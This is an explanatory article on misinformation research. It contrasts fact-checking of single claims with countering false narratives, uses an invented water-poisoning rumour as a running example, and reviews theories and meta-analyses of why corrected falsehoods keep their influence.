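# Fact-checking single claims versus countering false narratives when AI produces falsehoods at scale

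## Items, claims and narratives, and the ways of answering them

Fact-checking means comparing a public statement with the evidence and publishing a verdict. Organisations such as Snopes in the United States, Full Fact in Britain and StopFake in Ukraine do this for statements already in circulation, and social media companies have used such verdicts to attach warnings to posts or show them to fewer people. The work has grown along with concern about misinformation, which *Countering Misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter, 2023) defines as any false or misleading information, including facts taken out of context. Disinformation is a narrower term for falsehoods that someone spreads to do harm.

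Fact-checkers usually check one statement at a time. But many false statements belong to a larger account and support one another, and a person may stop believing one of them and still believe the account. Generative AI models, which write text or make images on request, have made it easy to produce more statements for the same account. Whether correction can still work depends partly on what one is trying to correct, and researchers use the same few terms to mean different things.

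### An invented case

Suppose a rumour takes hold in a city that the water company has poisoned the supply and is hiding it. Nothing of the kind has happened. Five claims circulate in support of the rumour, all of them false:

1. An independent laboratory found lead in the tap water at forty times the legal limit.
2. Kidney failure at the city hospital has tripled since the company opened its new treatment plant.
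3. The company deleted its water test records for March.
4. The company dismissed a chemist who tried to report the contamination.
5. The company's directors have bottled water delivered to their homes.

Each claim appears in about two hundred posts, videos and comments, which makes roughly a thousand in all.

An item is one of those thousand pieces of content. A claim is a single checkable statement, which many items may repeat in different words. For example, "lab finds lead 40x over limit" and "they tested our taps and it's forty times what the law allows" are two items that make one claim. *Claim matching* software identifies items that make the same claim. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) gives a practical test, in which two messages match if one fact-check could serve both. An item can also contain several claims, or none.

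A story is a detailed account of one event, with people and causes. For example, a woman fills a glass from the kitchen tap for her son, he is in hospital by evening, and a nurse tells her that he is the ninth child that week. The story doesn't name the nurse, and the hospital keeps no count of "children that week", so a fact-checker has little to work with. A reader may still come away believing something close to claim 2.

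A narrative is the causal account that links the claims and stories. Here, it is that the company poisoned the water, knows that it did, and is covering it up. The lead is the harm and the kidney failure is its consequence. The deleted records and the dismissed chemist are the cover-up, and the bottled water is the sign that the directors know. People can also use the narrative to interpret later events, taking a company van in the street for a clean-up crew and a denial from the company for more of the cover-up.

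Other papers define narratives differently. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *From Repetition to Recognition*, point out that no definition of narrative applies everywhere. They use the "superclaim", a full sentence that a reader could agree or disagree with and that is general enough to group many texts. "The company is hiding a poisoning" would qualify, while "water quality" would be only a topic. Nikolaidis, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2025), in *PolyNarrative*, define a narrative as a recurring claim, open or implied, that promotes one interpretation of a news topic, with narrower claims beneath it as "sub-narratives". They considered a fuller definition, with events at two or more points in time and possibly a causal link, but found that it was not enough to build a concrete set of labels.

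A list compiled by the Ukrainian fact-checkers VoxCheck is a real hierarchy of this kind. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (Vistak, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort messages. One narrative on the list is that the West controls Ukraine and uses it for its own purposes, and one specific claim under it is that the United States is using Ukraine to weaken Europe. Other papers define the term differently. *Specious Sites* (2023) uses "narrative" and "story" interchangeably for a collection of documents about the same event or issue. *Mapping News Narratives Using LLMs and Narrative-Structured Text Embeddings* (2024) describes a cultural narrative as something abstracted from individual stories, through which people in a community make sense of new information, which is closest to the sense used here. Because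 the definitions differ, a system or experiment said to deal with "narratives" may have dealt only with one claim repeated many times.

A narrative does not need false claims either. Suppose the company really did shut a pumping station for a week in March, for repairs. A fact-checker would have to rate a post about the closure as true, even though it would still support the rumour. In *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, Claire Wardle (2023) gives the example of an invented woman, Lynda, who uses accurate snippets from official sources, such as a disclaimer about known side effects, to support the idea that vaccines are a tool of population control. Wardle argues that platforms judge posts one by one, while people are influenced by the narratives the posts fit into. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025) also argues that claims checkers have debunked separately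 can still persuade as a coherent whole. Both arguments are based on observation, and neither work tests them by correcting claims for some people and the narrative for others.

Many falsehoods have no narrative behind them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) separates posts tied to a known conspiracy theory or wider misleading narrative from the rest. One of its sample posts, about the ruthless suppression of cancer cures, is clearly part of such a narrative. Another, about an American football team naming its starting quarterback, seems to be just a mistake or a hoax, and a fact-check is probably enough for posts like that.

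### What each response acts on

A fact-check acts on a claim. The checker rings the laboratory, learns that it never tested the water, and publishes the finding that claim 1 is false. The verdict covers all two hundred items that repeat the claim, if a person or program connects them to it, but it does not address claims 2 to 5. A label acts on an item, so a platform that wants to label the whole rumour must make a thousand decisions. A counter-narrative acts on the whole account by telling residents what did happen in March and why the hospital was busy. It replaces five fact-checks or a thousand labels with one response, but that response is much harder to produce, because somebody has to know the true explanation and residents have to trust whoever gives it.

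Researchers have tested many ways of responding, and most of them fall into a few families.

A correction, or debunking, is shown after a falsehood and explains that it is false and, usually, why. The *Debunking Handbook*, a 2020 guide by a group of researchers, recommends opening with the fact, warning that a falsehood is coming, mentioning the falsehood once, explaining how it misleads, and then restating the fact.

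Inoculation, or prebunking, takes place before people see a falsehood. Like a vaccine, it exposes them to a weakened example, along with a warning that someone may try to mislead them and a refutation. An issue-based version would prepare residents for claim 1 specifically. A technique-based version would teach them to be wary of any post that cites a laboratory without naming it, which covers more claims but less precisely.

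Labels are short notices attached to an item or its source, such as "false, according to independent fact-checkers" or a rating of a news site's reliability. Platforms can apply them automatically by classifying new content or matching it against known falsehoods. On X, formerly Twitter, users write and rate short corrections called Community Notes, and a note appears on a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

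Replacing the explanation means offering a true cause in place of the false one. For a single claim, this is a *causal alternative*. For example, a reply might explain that the March records are missing from the website because the company changed its software, and then provide them. For a whole narrative, the replacement is a counter-narrative. This approach overlaps with correction, since a good correction often includes an alternative explanation, but saying only "this is false" doesn't explain what happened to the records.

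Action against the source reduces the supply of falsehoods. A platform can suspend the accounts behind the rumour, show their posts to fewer people or cut off their advertising income, and a state can legislate. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods allows the authorities to make people publish a correction of what they spread. Unlike fact-checks, such measures can affect claims that nobody has written yet. They also carry the greatest danger of censorship, and Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, ask researchers to weigh such side effects alongside the intended effects.

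Other measures include media-literacy lessons and prompts that remind people to think about accuracy before they share. Psychologists have mostly studied ways to help individual readers. In *Empowering Individuals*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes a toolbox of tested measures that deals only with individual behaviour, leaving aside recommendation algorithms and the economic incentives for sensational content.

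### What studies measure

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a falsehood, show some of them a response to it, and then ask questions. The most direct outcome is belief, which researchers measure by asking how accurate a statement is, such as the claim that a laboratory found lead in the water. Inference is less direct. Researchers ask a question people could answer with or without the falsehood, such as why the hospital might be busy, and count how often the answers draw on poisoning. They may also ask whether people would share the post or, more rarely, observe whether they do. In this example, attitude would be trust in the water company, and behaviour would be whether residents stop drinking tap water. The choice of outcome matters because a response can change one without changing another. For example, someone may accept that the laboratory test never took place and still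 buy bottled water.

Studies that include both true and false items can measure discernment, the ability to tell true from false. Without true items, an intervention can look successful when it has only made people believe everything less, including a genuine notice to boil water.

The review *What do we study when we study misinformation?* gives a fairly good picture of how often researchers use each measure. It covers 759 studies, published between 2016 and mid-2022, in which researchers showed people real-world misinformation. Of these, 78% measured belief, about 18% attitudes and about 18% the intention to share. Under 2% measured actual behaviour, nearly always online. Fewer than 7% left any delay between showing the falsehood and asking the questions, and most of the textual falsehoods were one or two sentences long. The review undercounts inference questions because it excluded experiments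 about invented events, where such questions are common. Even so, the typical participant is much more like a resident who reads claim 1 once and answers a question about it a minute later than one who meets all five claims over several months.

Results come in two main units. A percentage point is a plain difference between two percentages: if 40% of people believe a claim without a correction and 30% believe it with one, the correction lowered belief by 10 percentage points (and by a quarter, which sounds like more and is the same change). Where people answer on a scale, researchers often report an effect size, written d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

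d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate claim 1 on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating is 4.6 without a correction and 3.8 with one, and the standard deviation is 1.6. Then d is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the corrected group is more doubtful than about 69% of the uncorrected group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because d depends on the spread of ratings, the same shift in the average gives a larger d when people's ratings are more alike, so comparisons between quite different studies are rough.

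These units help resolve an apparent contradiction in reviews of the field, which state both that corrections reduce belief and that they leave a residue. In a hypothetical experiment, three groups rate their belief in claim 1 from 0 to 100. Those who never saw it average 15, those who saw it without a correction average 55, and those who saw it and then a correction average 25. The correction removed 30 points of belief compared with the uncorrected group, but 10 points remain compared with the group that never saw the claim. Psychologists call this remainder the continued influence effect. Both statements are true because they rest on different comparisons. An experiment needs the first group to detect a residue and the second to show that the correction had any effect.

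A narrative requires a further comparison, because refuting claim 1 might lower belief in claims 2 to 5, leave it unchanged, or even raise it. This effect on neighbouring claims is called *spillover*, and the case for answering claims one at a time depends heavily on it. If spillover is strong, one or two good corrections could weaken the whole rumour. Otherwise the checker has to refute all five claims and any new ones that appear.

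### What generative models change

Before such models existed, anyone who wanted to spread the water rumour had to write the posts or pay people to write them. Copying one post many times was cheaper, but it made the copies easy to find. A language model can reword claim 1 in two hundred ways, in the voice of a worried parent or a retired plumber, for very little money. This adds items but no new claims, so good claim matching should handle much of the increase.

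New supporting claims are a bigger difficulty. Once a checker has dealt with a claim about one laboratory, a model can add claims about a second laboratory, a leaked email or a sick dog, and each needs a fresh check. Checkers can use the same models to find repeated claims and draft replies, so they can work faster too. But the evidence often lies outside the text, and checkers still have to wait for people, such as the laboratory's staff, to answer their questions.

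Keeping the claims consistent used to take effort as well. When many people add to a rumour, one post blames lead and another pesticide, and posts give different years for the treatment plant's opening. A checker can point to these contradictions. A model given everything written so far can fit the sixth claim to the dates, names and motives in the first five. This makes the claims more coherent, but not necessarily more accurate.

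Finding out how far anyone has used models in this way, and how many people saw the output, requires observation in the field. But the low cost is already reason to ask whether correcting claims one at a time, with or without AI, can reduce belief in a false narrative when new claims for it cost almost nothing, and whether any of the other responses do better. The answer depends only partly on speed. Residents might still think the company is hiding something even if a checker refutes every claim within the hour. It might also be enough to refute only a few claims in time, if refuting one makes people doubt the rest.

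## Theories of why a corrected falsehood keeps its influence

Whether refuting a few claims can weaken a whole narrative depends partly on why refuted claims continue to influence people. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly with invented news reports. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) describes a classic example from Johnson and Seifert. Participants read that a warehouse had burned down because someone stored volatile materials carelessly, and later read that this was wrong. They acknowledged the correction but still drew on the careless storage when answering questions about the fire. Researchers disagree about what goes wrong here, and even about whether anything does.

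### A gap in the explanation

According to the mental-model account, people who read about an event build a picture of it, including what caused what. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, call this picture a situation model, which includes the reader's own inferences and feelings, such as anger at a company. To accept a correction, the reader has to remove part of the picture, and if that part was a cause, its effects are left unexplained. The reader can leave them unexplained, find another cause, or keep using the old one, and many people seem to prefer a complete but false account to a true one with a gap.

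A resident who has accepted most of the water rumour might believe that the new plant put lead in the water, that the lead damaged people's kidneys, and that the company deleted its records because they showed the lead. Then a fact-checker reports that no laboratory found any lead. If she stops believing there was lead, she no longer has an explanation for the kidney patients or the missing records.

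The account predicts that a falsehood will be harder to correct when more of the story depends on it, and easier when the correction supplies another cause. Hey and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found both effects, although the falsehood often kept some influence even when the correction offered a good alternative.

If this account applies to narratives, other claims can fill the gap that a correction leaves. A resident who stops believing in the laboratory test can still believe the claims about the dismissed chemist and the directors' bottled water. She may accept the correction easily because the poisoning story is still complete without the test. Checkers could then correct one claim after another with little effect on the narrative, until they refuted one that nothing else could replace. This is an inference, because the experiments behind the theory mostly involve one event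 with one false cause.

Hey and colleagues ran the most direct test of the account so far. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down after dead fish appeared, that a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then that no evidence incriminated the company. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned how credible the source was just before its statement, and others just after. The researchers asked open questions after the accusation and again after the retraction, to measure how much each reader's understanding of the event relied on the company's guilt.

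When readers knew the source's credibility in advance, it affected how much they went on blaming the company, largely by shaping their picture of the event. When they learned it just afterwards, it had no effect, even though they knew it long before the final questions. Credibility therefore seems to matter while people are taking the information in. The support for this theory is only partial, because readers' picture of the event accounted for only part of the effect of the retractor's credibility, and the theory could not explain some other effects. Asking readers twice to think about the event may also have made them build a fuller picture than they otherwise would have.

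### Remembering the claim without the correction

The retrieval account places the problem later, when people try to remember. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) explains that the falsehood and its correction both stay in memory and compete. In one version of the account, the correction attaches a "false" tag to the claim, and a person can remember the claim without the tag but not the reverse. Familiar claims also come to mind automatically, whereas it takes effort to recall where and how one learned that a claim was wrong.

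A resident might read the false claim about lead ten times and the correction once. A month later, when a neighbour mentions a relative with kidney trouble, the resident might remember the claim but not the correction. This fits evidence cited by Ecker and colleagues that people rely more on a corrected falsehood if they have seen it more often, if more time has passed, or if they are older.

This account predicts that each new claim in a narrative about the water company would remind people of old ones, so a sixth claim could revive the first, even if a checker refuted it weeks before. Two hundred rewordings of one claim would also make it more familiar than a single post could. Ecker and colleagues note that repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, sometimes for months and even when people know better. If the account is right, checkers would have to repeat their corrections about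 as persistently as others repeat the claims. However, repeating the falsehood within a correction is probably safe. In the eye-movement study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers relied less on a falsehood when the correction explicitly reminded them of it.

Sanderson and colleagues tried to separate the mental-model and retrieval accounts by making corrections harder to integrate. People tend to divide experience into separate events when they change location, so moving to another room between reading a falsehood and its retraction should make the two harder to connect. If the mental-model account is right, moving should increase the falsehood's continued influence. Among 112 students who read the two parts of a report in the same room or in different rooms, moving made no difference. In a second experiment, moving virtually reduced the influence. This fits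 the retrieval account better, since the move may have made the retraction easier to recall separately. Brain-imaging results also conflict. One study found a difference while people read retractions, but a follow-up pointed to retrieval instead.

The two accounts are compatible, because a reader who never worked a correction into her picture of an event will also have fewer cues for remembering the correction. But continued influence may be more deliberate than either account suggests, since both treat it as a failure of memory. In the preprint *To be continued*, which covers six experiments with 1,446 people, participants frequently relied on a falsehood even when they recognised it as misleading. They said they used it because it was relevant and explained things.

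The preprint's explanation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If five causes of the hospital's full wards seem equally likely, the entropy is about 2.3 bits. If one cause has a 90% chance and the other four share the rest equally, it is about 0.7 bits. The theory is that a falsehood that explains a lot keeps uncertainty low with little mental effort, and a bare retraction raises it again. The experiments support the observation about deliberate use better than they support this theory. The researchers proposed it to explain the results together and have not yet tested it on new ones.

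### When some remaining belief is reasonable

Calling continued influence an error assumes that a correction should return people to where they started. The Bayesian account questions that assumption. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the idea is true ÷ how likely it is if the idea is false)

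A correction is also evidence, and it may be too weak to cancel the original claim. Suppose hearing about the laboratory triples the odds of a poisoning in a resident's mind. She then reads a denial from someone she only half trusts, and thinks the denial would be twice as likely if there had been no poisoning as if there had been one. The denial halves the odds, to one and a half times their starting level. A psychologist would record this as continued influence, although she has made no mistake.

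Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, built a fuller version as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. It includes each source's reliability and the fact that the corrector speaks second. A corrector who knows the first report may be responding to it, so the two statements are not independent. The researchers asked 101 people for the probabilities the network needed, such as how likely an unreliable police officer would be to make a false report. In networks built from these answers, belief stayed above its starting level after a correction, and the sources lost credibility instead.

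When participants rated statements about the news reports, they showed the usual continued influence. But when the researchers asked them directly how probable the original claim was, they lowered their belief further than the network implied they should. The journal article, *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen, 2020), added an analysis of individuals. Many participants accepted the assumptions under which some continued belief is rational, but very few carried out the full update. The account therefore shows that keeping some belief in a corrected claim can be reasonable, but not that people keep it for that reason.

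Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, applied the method to politics. They told 200 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, that a prosecutor had accused a fictional politician of taking a bribe, and then that another prosecutor had denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points on a 100-point scale and then returned to within 3 points of its starting level, whichever party the politician belonged to. Party did affect the accuser's perceived reliability, which fell by about 18 points when he accused someone from the participant's own party and by about 10 when he accused someone from the other party.

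This is encouraging, and it fits a Bayesian account in which both prosecutors seem about equally reliable. But the accusation moved people by only 8 points, which left little to correct, and the politician was fictional, so nobody had an existing opinion. A narrative that the authorities are lying is harder to correct, because people who believe it have a reason to distrust those who issue corrections.

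### Five claims and one narrative

The same arithmetic shows what claim-by-claim correction could achieve at best against the water rumour. Suppose a resident starts with odds of 1 to 50, or about 2%, that the company poisoned the water, and each of the five claims is three times as likely to reach her if the company did it as if it didn't. Together the claims multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which gives 243 to 50, or 83%. A correction that she fully accepts removes one factor of three, which lowers the odds to 81 to 50, or 62%.

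| Claims debunked | Odds of a poisoning | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 to 50 | 83% |
| 1 | 81 to 50 | 62% |
| 2 | 27 to 50 | 35% |
| 3 | 9 to 50 | 15% |
| 4 | 3 to 50 | 6% |
| 5 | 1 to 50 | 2% |

After one perfect correction, the resident still thinks the company probably did it. After three, she thinks it probably didn't, even though two claims remain uncorrected. If she instead learns that all five claims come from one source and counts them as one, the odds are 3 to 50 and her belief is 6%, with nothing debunked. Four successful fact-checks would lower her belief by the same amount.

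This result assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that once we know whether the company poisoned the water, hearing one claim doesn't change how likely we are to hear the others. If one person or one language model wrote all five, they aren't independent, and a resident who doesn't know that will believe the rumour far more than she should. Independence also implies that debunking one claim doesn't change the strength of the others, but in practice she might trust the rest less. If each remaining claim only doubled the odds after the first correction, her belief would fall to 24% instead of 62%.

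The second assumption is that she accepts each correction completely. If every debunked claim still multiplied the odds by 1.5, refuting all five would leave her at 13%, more than six times her starting level. A correction might also have no effect. A guilty company would deny a poisoning just as an innocent one would, so its denial is no evidence either way, and she stays at 83%. She also stays there if somebody supplies an equally persuasive new claim each time a checker removes one.

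People's other beliefs also affect how they interpret new evidence. A survey of 1,642 Americans during the 2020 presidential vote count, covered in Neuroscience News's *The Key to Debunking False Beliefs Is by Addressing Underlying Belief Systems*, asked about hypothetical results. Respondents' belief in election fraud rose if their candidate lost and fell if he won. This could be explained by a Bayesian model of three linked beliefs: who had really won the most votes, how common fraud was, and which side it helped. Someone who is sure that her candidate really won the most votes will take an announced defeat as evidence of fraud. Arguing with her about fraud alone may achieve less than changing her mind about how people voted.

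Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, start from motives rather than probabilities. They propose that people resist corrections to protect their identity, values and standing with others. The more people tie a narrative to their identity, the less the figures above would apply.

### Choosing between whole accounts

Research on juries suggests that people often compare complete stories rather than adding up evidence piece by piece, as they do in the calculation. In the story model of Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors turn scattered testimony into a narrative of what happened, filling the gaps with their own knowledge, and then look for the verdict that fits it best. According to Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, a convincing story covers most of the evidence and is coherent, meaning consistent, plausible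 and complete. It should also be unique, since a second coherent story makes people less certain of the first.

Hastie and Pennington apply their model to the 1995 murder trial of the American football star O.J. Simpson. The prosecution told one story, with a timeline running from 9:36 p.m., when Simpson parted from his house guest, to his departure for the airport just after 11. The defence offered several, including one in which detectives decided too early that Simpson was guilty and planted blood to secure a conviction, and another in which careless technicians contaminated the samples. Neither of these stories identified the killer, but each gave jurors another explanation for the blood. Hastie and Pennington developed this account after the acquittal, so the trial illustrates the model but does not test it.

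If the model is right, a checker should offer a rival story that covers the same evidence, since finding faults in the old one may not be enough. The model also gives reason to doubt the fall to 6% in the water calculation. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington write that consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of the sources. If residents behave the same way, learning that one person invented all five claims might affect them much less than the calculation implies, because the story would be as consistent as before. Hastie and Pennington's research covered ordinary criminal cases but not racially or politically charged ones.

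More evidence doesn't necessarily decide between competing stories. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* describes computer simulations of how well jurors' stories held together. When the researchers linked these stories to the inconsistent trial testimony, the stories of two jurors who had reached very different verdicts both became more coherent.

The economics paper *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) treats competing accounts mathematically, assuming that people adopt whichever account makes the known facts most likely. In its main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor starts with every success rate equally likely. The true account is that a single rate applies to all five companies, which puts the sixth company's chances at 57%. A persuader says that the entrepreneur has changed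 and only the last three count, which raises the estimate to 80%. Under the true account, the observed sequence has a probability of 1 in 60. Under the false account, the two failures have a probability of 1/3 and the three successes 1/4, or 1 in 12 together. The false account makes the record five times as likely, so the investor believes it.

The same thing could happen with the water rumour even if every claim in it were true, so that the pumping station did close, the March records did vanish from the website, and the hospital was unusually busy. If these events had separate, innocent causes, their probabilities might be 20%, 20% and 50%, so all three would occur together only 2% of the time. If the company had poisoned the water, the probabilities might be 50%, 50% and 80%, so all three would occur together 20% of the time. A Bayesian who began with odds of 1 to 50 on a poisoning would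 then put its probability at 17%. People who simply choose the explanation that fits the events better would believe in the poisoning.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that truth is most vulnerable when events are fairly random, because a persuader can fit a false account to patterns in the noise. Persuaders also do better with private messages fitted to each person than with one message for everybody. But an account that fits so well that nothing seems surprising gives people little reason to change their minds, so competing persuaders tend to leave people close to where they began. These results assume that people cannot think up accounts themselves and do not allow for how easily a persuader can devise one after seeing the facts. The main results held when the economists relaxed some of their assumptions about how trusting people are.

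In Eliaz and Spiegler's *A Model of Competing Narratives* (2020), people choose the narrative that gives them the most hope. A narrative in the model is a set of arrows showing what causes what, which people apply to accurate statistics. In one example, a hostile foreign regime has a 50% chance of falling, whatever policy other countries adopt. Nationalism there is strong only when the policy is hawkish and the regime survives.

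In the steady state of the model, policy is hawkish about 59% of the time, which makes nationalism weak about 71% of the time. Doves believe that sanctions strengthen nationalism, which protects the regime. Nationalism is always weak under a dovish policy, and the regime falls in 71% of the periods when nationalism is weak, so doves expect their policy to work 71% of the time. Hawks believe that nationalism comes and goes by itself and that sanctions work when it is weak. The regime has always fallen when sanctions coincided with weak nationalism, so hawks also expect their policy to work 71% of the time. Both sides use correct figures but draw the wrong conclusions about the policy.

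In this model, people choose a narrative together with a policy, so even a story about a poisoned water supply can be hopeful if it comes with a remedy. "The directors did it, so remove them" offers one, while "several unrelated things went wrong" does not. There is some empirical support for this kind of choice. In *Competing Narratives in Action*, by Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, a model in which people partly believe what they want to could explain which narratives they adopted about an infectious disease. Exposure to conflicting information also influenced switching between narratives. The newer *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) shows how media that seek to keep their audience engaged could profit from combining false narratives with biased information, and how this could polarise people.

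### Predictions that experiments can check

Testing people again weeks after a correction is one fairly clean way to compare these theories. If a falsehood keeps its influence mainly because people forget the correction, the correction's effect should shrink over those weeks, and new posts about the same subject should bring the old claim back. If the main problem is that the correction leaves a gap in the explanation, adding a true cause should help more than repeating the denial.

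Experimenters can also measure whether refuting one claim lowers belief in the others. It should do so slightly even if the claims are independent, because each is less likely if nobody poisoned the water. A much larger fall would mean that people had begun to distrust the whole set, and no fall would suggest that they were judging each claim separately. Experimenters could tell people that several claims share a source to test whether they adjust their beliefs as Bayes' rule predicts or neglect the source, as Hastie and Pennington found jurors do.

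An experiment could test the story model and Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory by comparing five refutations with one rival account. Participants would first need to see a set of connected claims, because a single false sentence gives them no story to defend. Eliaz and Spiegler's theory is harder to test this way because it describes how public opinion shifts over long periods as policies change, so an experimenter would need records of what many people believed over years.

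## Experiments on correcting a single false claim

Much of the laboratory work on correction follows a procedure that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used in 1988 and Johnson and Seifert developed in 1994 with a story about a warehouse fire. The event is usually invented, so participants have no prior opinion about it, and each experiment normally tests a single falsehood.

### The warehouse fire

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated Johnson and Seifert's warehouse-fire experiment online with the original text. Participants read 15 short messages about the fire, one at a time, and could not go back. In the sixth, a police investigator implied that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. In the thirteenth, he corrected this, reporting that the closet had been empty before the fire. One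 group read both messages. Instead of the correction, a second group read that the injured firefighters had left hospital, so for them the cylinders remained the likely cause. A third group read the correction and then learned that the fire was arson.

Some of the questions that followed were about plain facts, such as what business the firm was in, and showed whether the groups remembered the report equally well. Others asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why the fire spread so quickly. Someone could answer these by blaming gas cylinders or bales of paper. Coders gave a point to each answer that blamed the paint or the cylinders, and no points to one that blamed "a lot of flammable things in the shop". With six inference questions, scores ran from 0 to 6.

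To measure how much influence remains after a correction, researchers usually add a group that never reads about the cylinders. Connor Desai and Reimers left this group out because they thought hardly anyone would suggest paint or gas cylinders unprompted, so they counted any score above zero as continued influence.

Connor Desai and Reimers ran four experiments with 476 people in all. In every one, participants kept using the falsehood after the correction, although most remembered the correction. When people wrote their own answers, the correction significantly reduced mentions of the cylinders in an experiment with 78 people but not in one with 157. When people divided points among ready-made answers, it made a significant difference with 166 people but not with 75. Connor Desai and Reimers conclude that a bare correction has a fairly small effect on written answers to this story, and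 that samples of the usual size are too small to detect it reliably. This may be why Johnson and Seifert found no significant reduction and some later researchers did.

The two larger experiments also included people who read the correction but not the falsehood. The correction said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and cylinders had been empty. These people mentioned the paint and cylinders about as often as people who had read both messages. The mental-model account does not easily explain this, since they never built a picture of the fire around the cylinders. They may have searched their memory for possible causes and recalled one without its context. If so, a correction can introduce a falsehood to people who had not seen it.

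### What the meta-analyses average

Four well-known meta-analyses, each of which averages the results of many experiments, seem to contradict each other. Their results range from a very large effect of correction to no detectable effect. Much of the disagreement arises because they averaged different comparisons.

Chan and colleagues (2017) and Walter and Murphy (2018) estimated how much corrections reduce the influence of a falsehood. Chan and Albarracín give the first result and quote the second in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020), Walter and Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to estimate how much of that influence remains after a correction. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín combined both kinds of comparison into one average, using only falsehoods about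 science, such as the claim that covid vaccines contain microchips.

Two of the four results are correlations (r), which range from −1 to 1. The table also gives their approximate d values, calculated by assuming groups of equal size.

| Meta-analysis | What it averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | Reduction in the falsehood's influence | d = 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Walter and Murphy, 2018 | Reduction in the falsehood's influence | r = 0.35 (d about 0.75) |
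| Walter and Tukachinsky | Influence that remains after correction | r = −0.05 (d about −0.1) |
| Chan and Albarracín, 2023 | Both, with the remaining influence counted as negative | d = 0.11 |

The first three results are compatible and suggest that corrections remove much of a falsehood's influence but leave a little. Walter and Tukachinsky's estimate of the remaining influence is small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

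The fourth result seemed to be bad news. Chan and Albarracín wrote in their abstract that attempts to debunk falsehoods about science "were, on average, not successful". They first reported an average effect of 0.19, based on 205 results from 74 reports, and the preprint *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation* still quotes that figure. Chan and Albarracín later found errors in their coding and revised the average to 0.11, based on 245 results from 75 studies. The revised 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.26, and neither version could rule out an average of zero.

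### Why one average came out near zero

In the hypothetical experiment on the claim about lead in the water, belief averaged 15 out of 100 among people who never saw the claim and 55 among those who saw it without a correction. Suppose it averaged 35 among those who saw both the claim and the correction. Chan and Albarracín would count the 20-point drop from 55 as +20 and the 20 points still remaining above 15 as −20. These average to zero, although the correction removed half of the belief that the claim had added.

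Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares this averaging to judging a diet. If someone wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet did nothing. Simmons used Chan and Albarracín's public data to calculate the two averages separately. Corrections lowered belief by d = 0.48, and the false claims' remaining influence after correction was d = −0.39. Both differed clearly from zero, but they nearly cancel out when averaged together.

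In October 2025, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They also examined 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 35% had used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing against false claims about science.

Chan and Albarracín replied that they had combined the two effects deliberately. They defined debunking as disproving a false belief rather than just weakening it, so an average of zero meant that the corrections had removed as much influence as remained. Their main preregistered aim was to find out what makes corrections work better or worse, which required as many results as possible, and only 28% of the experiments reported both effects.

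They also gave a statistical reason. Small studies produce scattered results, which should fall evenly on both sides of the average. Weak results were missing from the correction effects, perhaps because researchers had not published corrections that failed, and small remainders were missing from the results for remaining influence. When Chan and Albarracín pooled the two sets, the results were more even and showed no consistent sign of publication bias.

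This is a weak defence of the pooled average, because two opposite biases can cancel out while both remain. Chan and Albarracín write that a negative value would signal a backfire, but the average can be negative even when a correction lowers belief. If the corrected group in the water example averaged 45, the two effects would be +10 and −30, and their average would be −10. If researchers tend not to publish failed corrections, this publication bias probably makes the separate estimate of how well corrections work too high as well.

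The two sides also disagree about how other researchers had read the paper. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same 52 papers and found only six that used it to claim that corrections of science falsehoods do not work. They did not count several papers that called debunking ineffective, reasoning that these referred to the pooled debunking effect. Most readers would probably not notice the difference between that effect and corrections in general.

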